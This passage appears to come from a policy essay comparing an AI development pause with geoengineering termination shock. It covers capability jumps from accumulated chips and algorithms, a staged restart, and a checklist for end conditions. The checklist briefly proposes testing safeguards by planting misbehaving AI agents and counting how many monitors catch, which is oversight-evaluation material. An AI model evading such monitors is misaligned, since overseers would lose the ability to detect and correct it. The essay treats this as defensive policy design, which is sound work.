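The geoengineering researchers Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that a few "relatively simple" policies could keep this risk small. Stopping a programme that cooled the planet by less than 0.1°C would cause no significant shock, and governments could phase out a larger one by taking fifty years for each degree of cooling. After a sudden stop, governments would have a few months to resume aerosol injection, or a few weeks for marine cloud brightening, before temperatures rose quickly. Parker and Irvine therefore recommended spreading the equipment across many countries, keeping spares and guarding it well.

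McKinnon finds this far too optimistic about politics. If one country made the drones and another the particles, losing either could stop the programme, however widely the equipment was spread. Spare equipment could make matters worse, because a state that owned a backup fleet could gain control of the planet's temperature by sabotaging the main one. McKinnon would start from worst cases, which Parker and Irvine consider a poor basis for policy.

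### Chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause

The corresponding fear in AI is about restarting. If a pause stops large training runs but factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, the first model after the pause could be far more capable than the last one before it.

Suppose the computing power available for one training run doubles each year and algorithms improve sixfold a year, the central estimate used earlier. The table shows how much a developer's effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would have grown by the restart.

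| Length of pause | Chips and ideas accumulate | Only chips accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.1 times | 1.03 times |
| One year | 12 times | 2 times |
| Two years | 144 times | 4 times |

A pause as short as OpenAI's in August therefore carries little risk of a jump, but a long one carries considerable risk unless it also restricts research on algorithms. Even then, some alignment research will produce ideas that improve capabilities. Measurements of how companies divide their computing power, such as those Anthropic has proposed, would help outsiders see how much was building up.

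Without the pause, developers would probably have reached models at least this powerful, but they would have built several others on the way, and people could have learned from the faults of each. The harm would come from the speed of the change, as it does in termination shock, when the temperature returns roughly to where greenhouse gases would have taken it anyway.

A gradual restart would restore some of the missing steps. If regulators let effective computing power double immediately and then once every three months, developers would need nine months to use up a twelvefold accumulation. They would need 21 months to use up the 144-fold accumulation from a two-year pause, almost as long as the pause itself.

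### Where the likeness fails

Termination shock is the jump in temperature that would follow if geoengineering were deployed and then stopped. The jump in AI capabilities would instead come from lifting a restriction. Lifting a ban on geoengineering research would cause no jump in temperature, because nobody has a fleet of aircraft ready to start. The risk of termination shock is a reason for care before deploying geoengineering, but it is almost no evidence about whether ending an AI pause would be dangerous.

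A closer equivalent may be emerging in AI. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If a restriction switched off the defending models while attackers kept theirs, previously blocked attacks could suddenly succeed. A pause that leaves existing products running avoids this problem.

People also have more control over what happens after a pause in AI development ends. When solar geoengineering stops, the particles fall out of the air and warming returns unless someone starts spraying again. A more capable AI model appears only if a company trains it, and a regulator can refuse permission for the training. Leicht's warning that development would resume in a worse position therefore applies most strongly to a pause that ends all at once.

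A pause may end abruptly even if nobody intends it to. If a major country withdrew from a treaty, neither its companies nor their rivals would have a reason to restart gradually. McKinnon's criticism of Parker and Irvine applies here, because a gradual exit depends on cooperation just when cooperation has failed. Each side might also stockpile chips and ideas in case the other left first. Drafters should therefore try to limit what accumulates during the pause, as well as plan how to lift it.

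### A checklist for an end condition

A recent industry proposal leaves out how its limits would be set and enforced, as such proposals usually do. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, extend Pachocki's idea of common limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

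A usable end condition needs four things:

1. **A measurable test.** The forecast that Kaplan draws from pretraining loss can help to decide when to stop, but it cannot show whether people are able to control the model. A test for restarting should measure the safeguards, for instance by having outsiders plant misbehaving agents and counting how many the monitors catch. The restriction must also permit the research needed to pass.
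2. **A named judge.** The judge should gain nothing from either answer and should see all the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators publish their overall conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. A public regulator could read such evidence without publishing it, and could rule on it.
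3. **A review date.** By that date the judge should publish whether the developers have passed the test and, if they have not, what is missing. The CBD parties have reaffirmed their moratorium without ever setting a deadline for deciding whether its conditions are met.
4. **A default if no agreement is reached.** If a restriction lapses unless governments renew it, those who want to resume need only cause delay. If it continues until governments agree to lift it, those who never want it lifted need only refuse. For frontier AI, a reasonable default would be to allow one small, fixed increase in training compute and then require another review.
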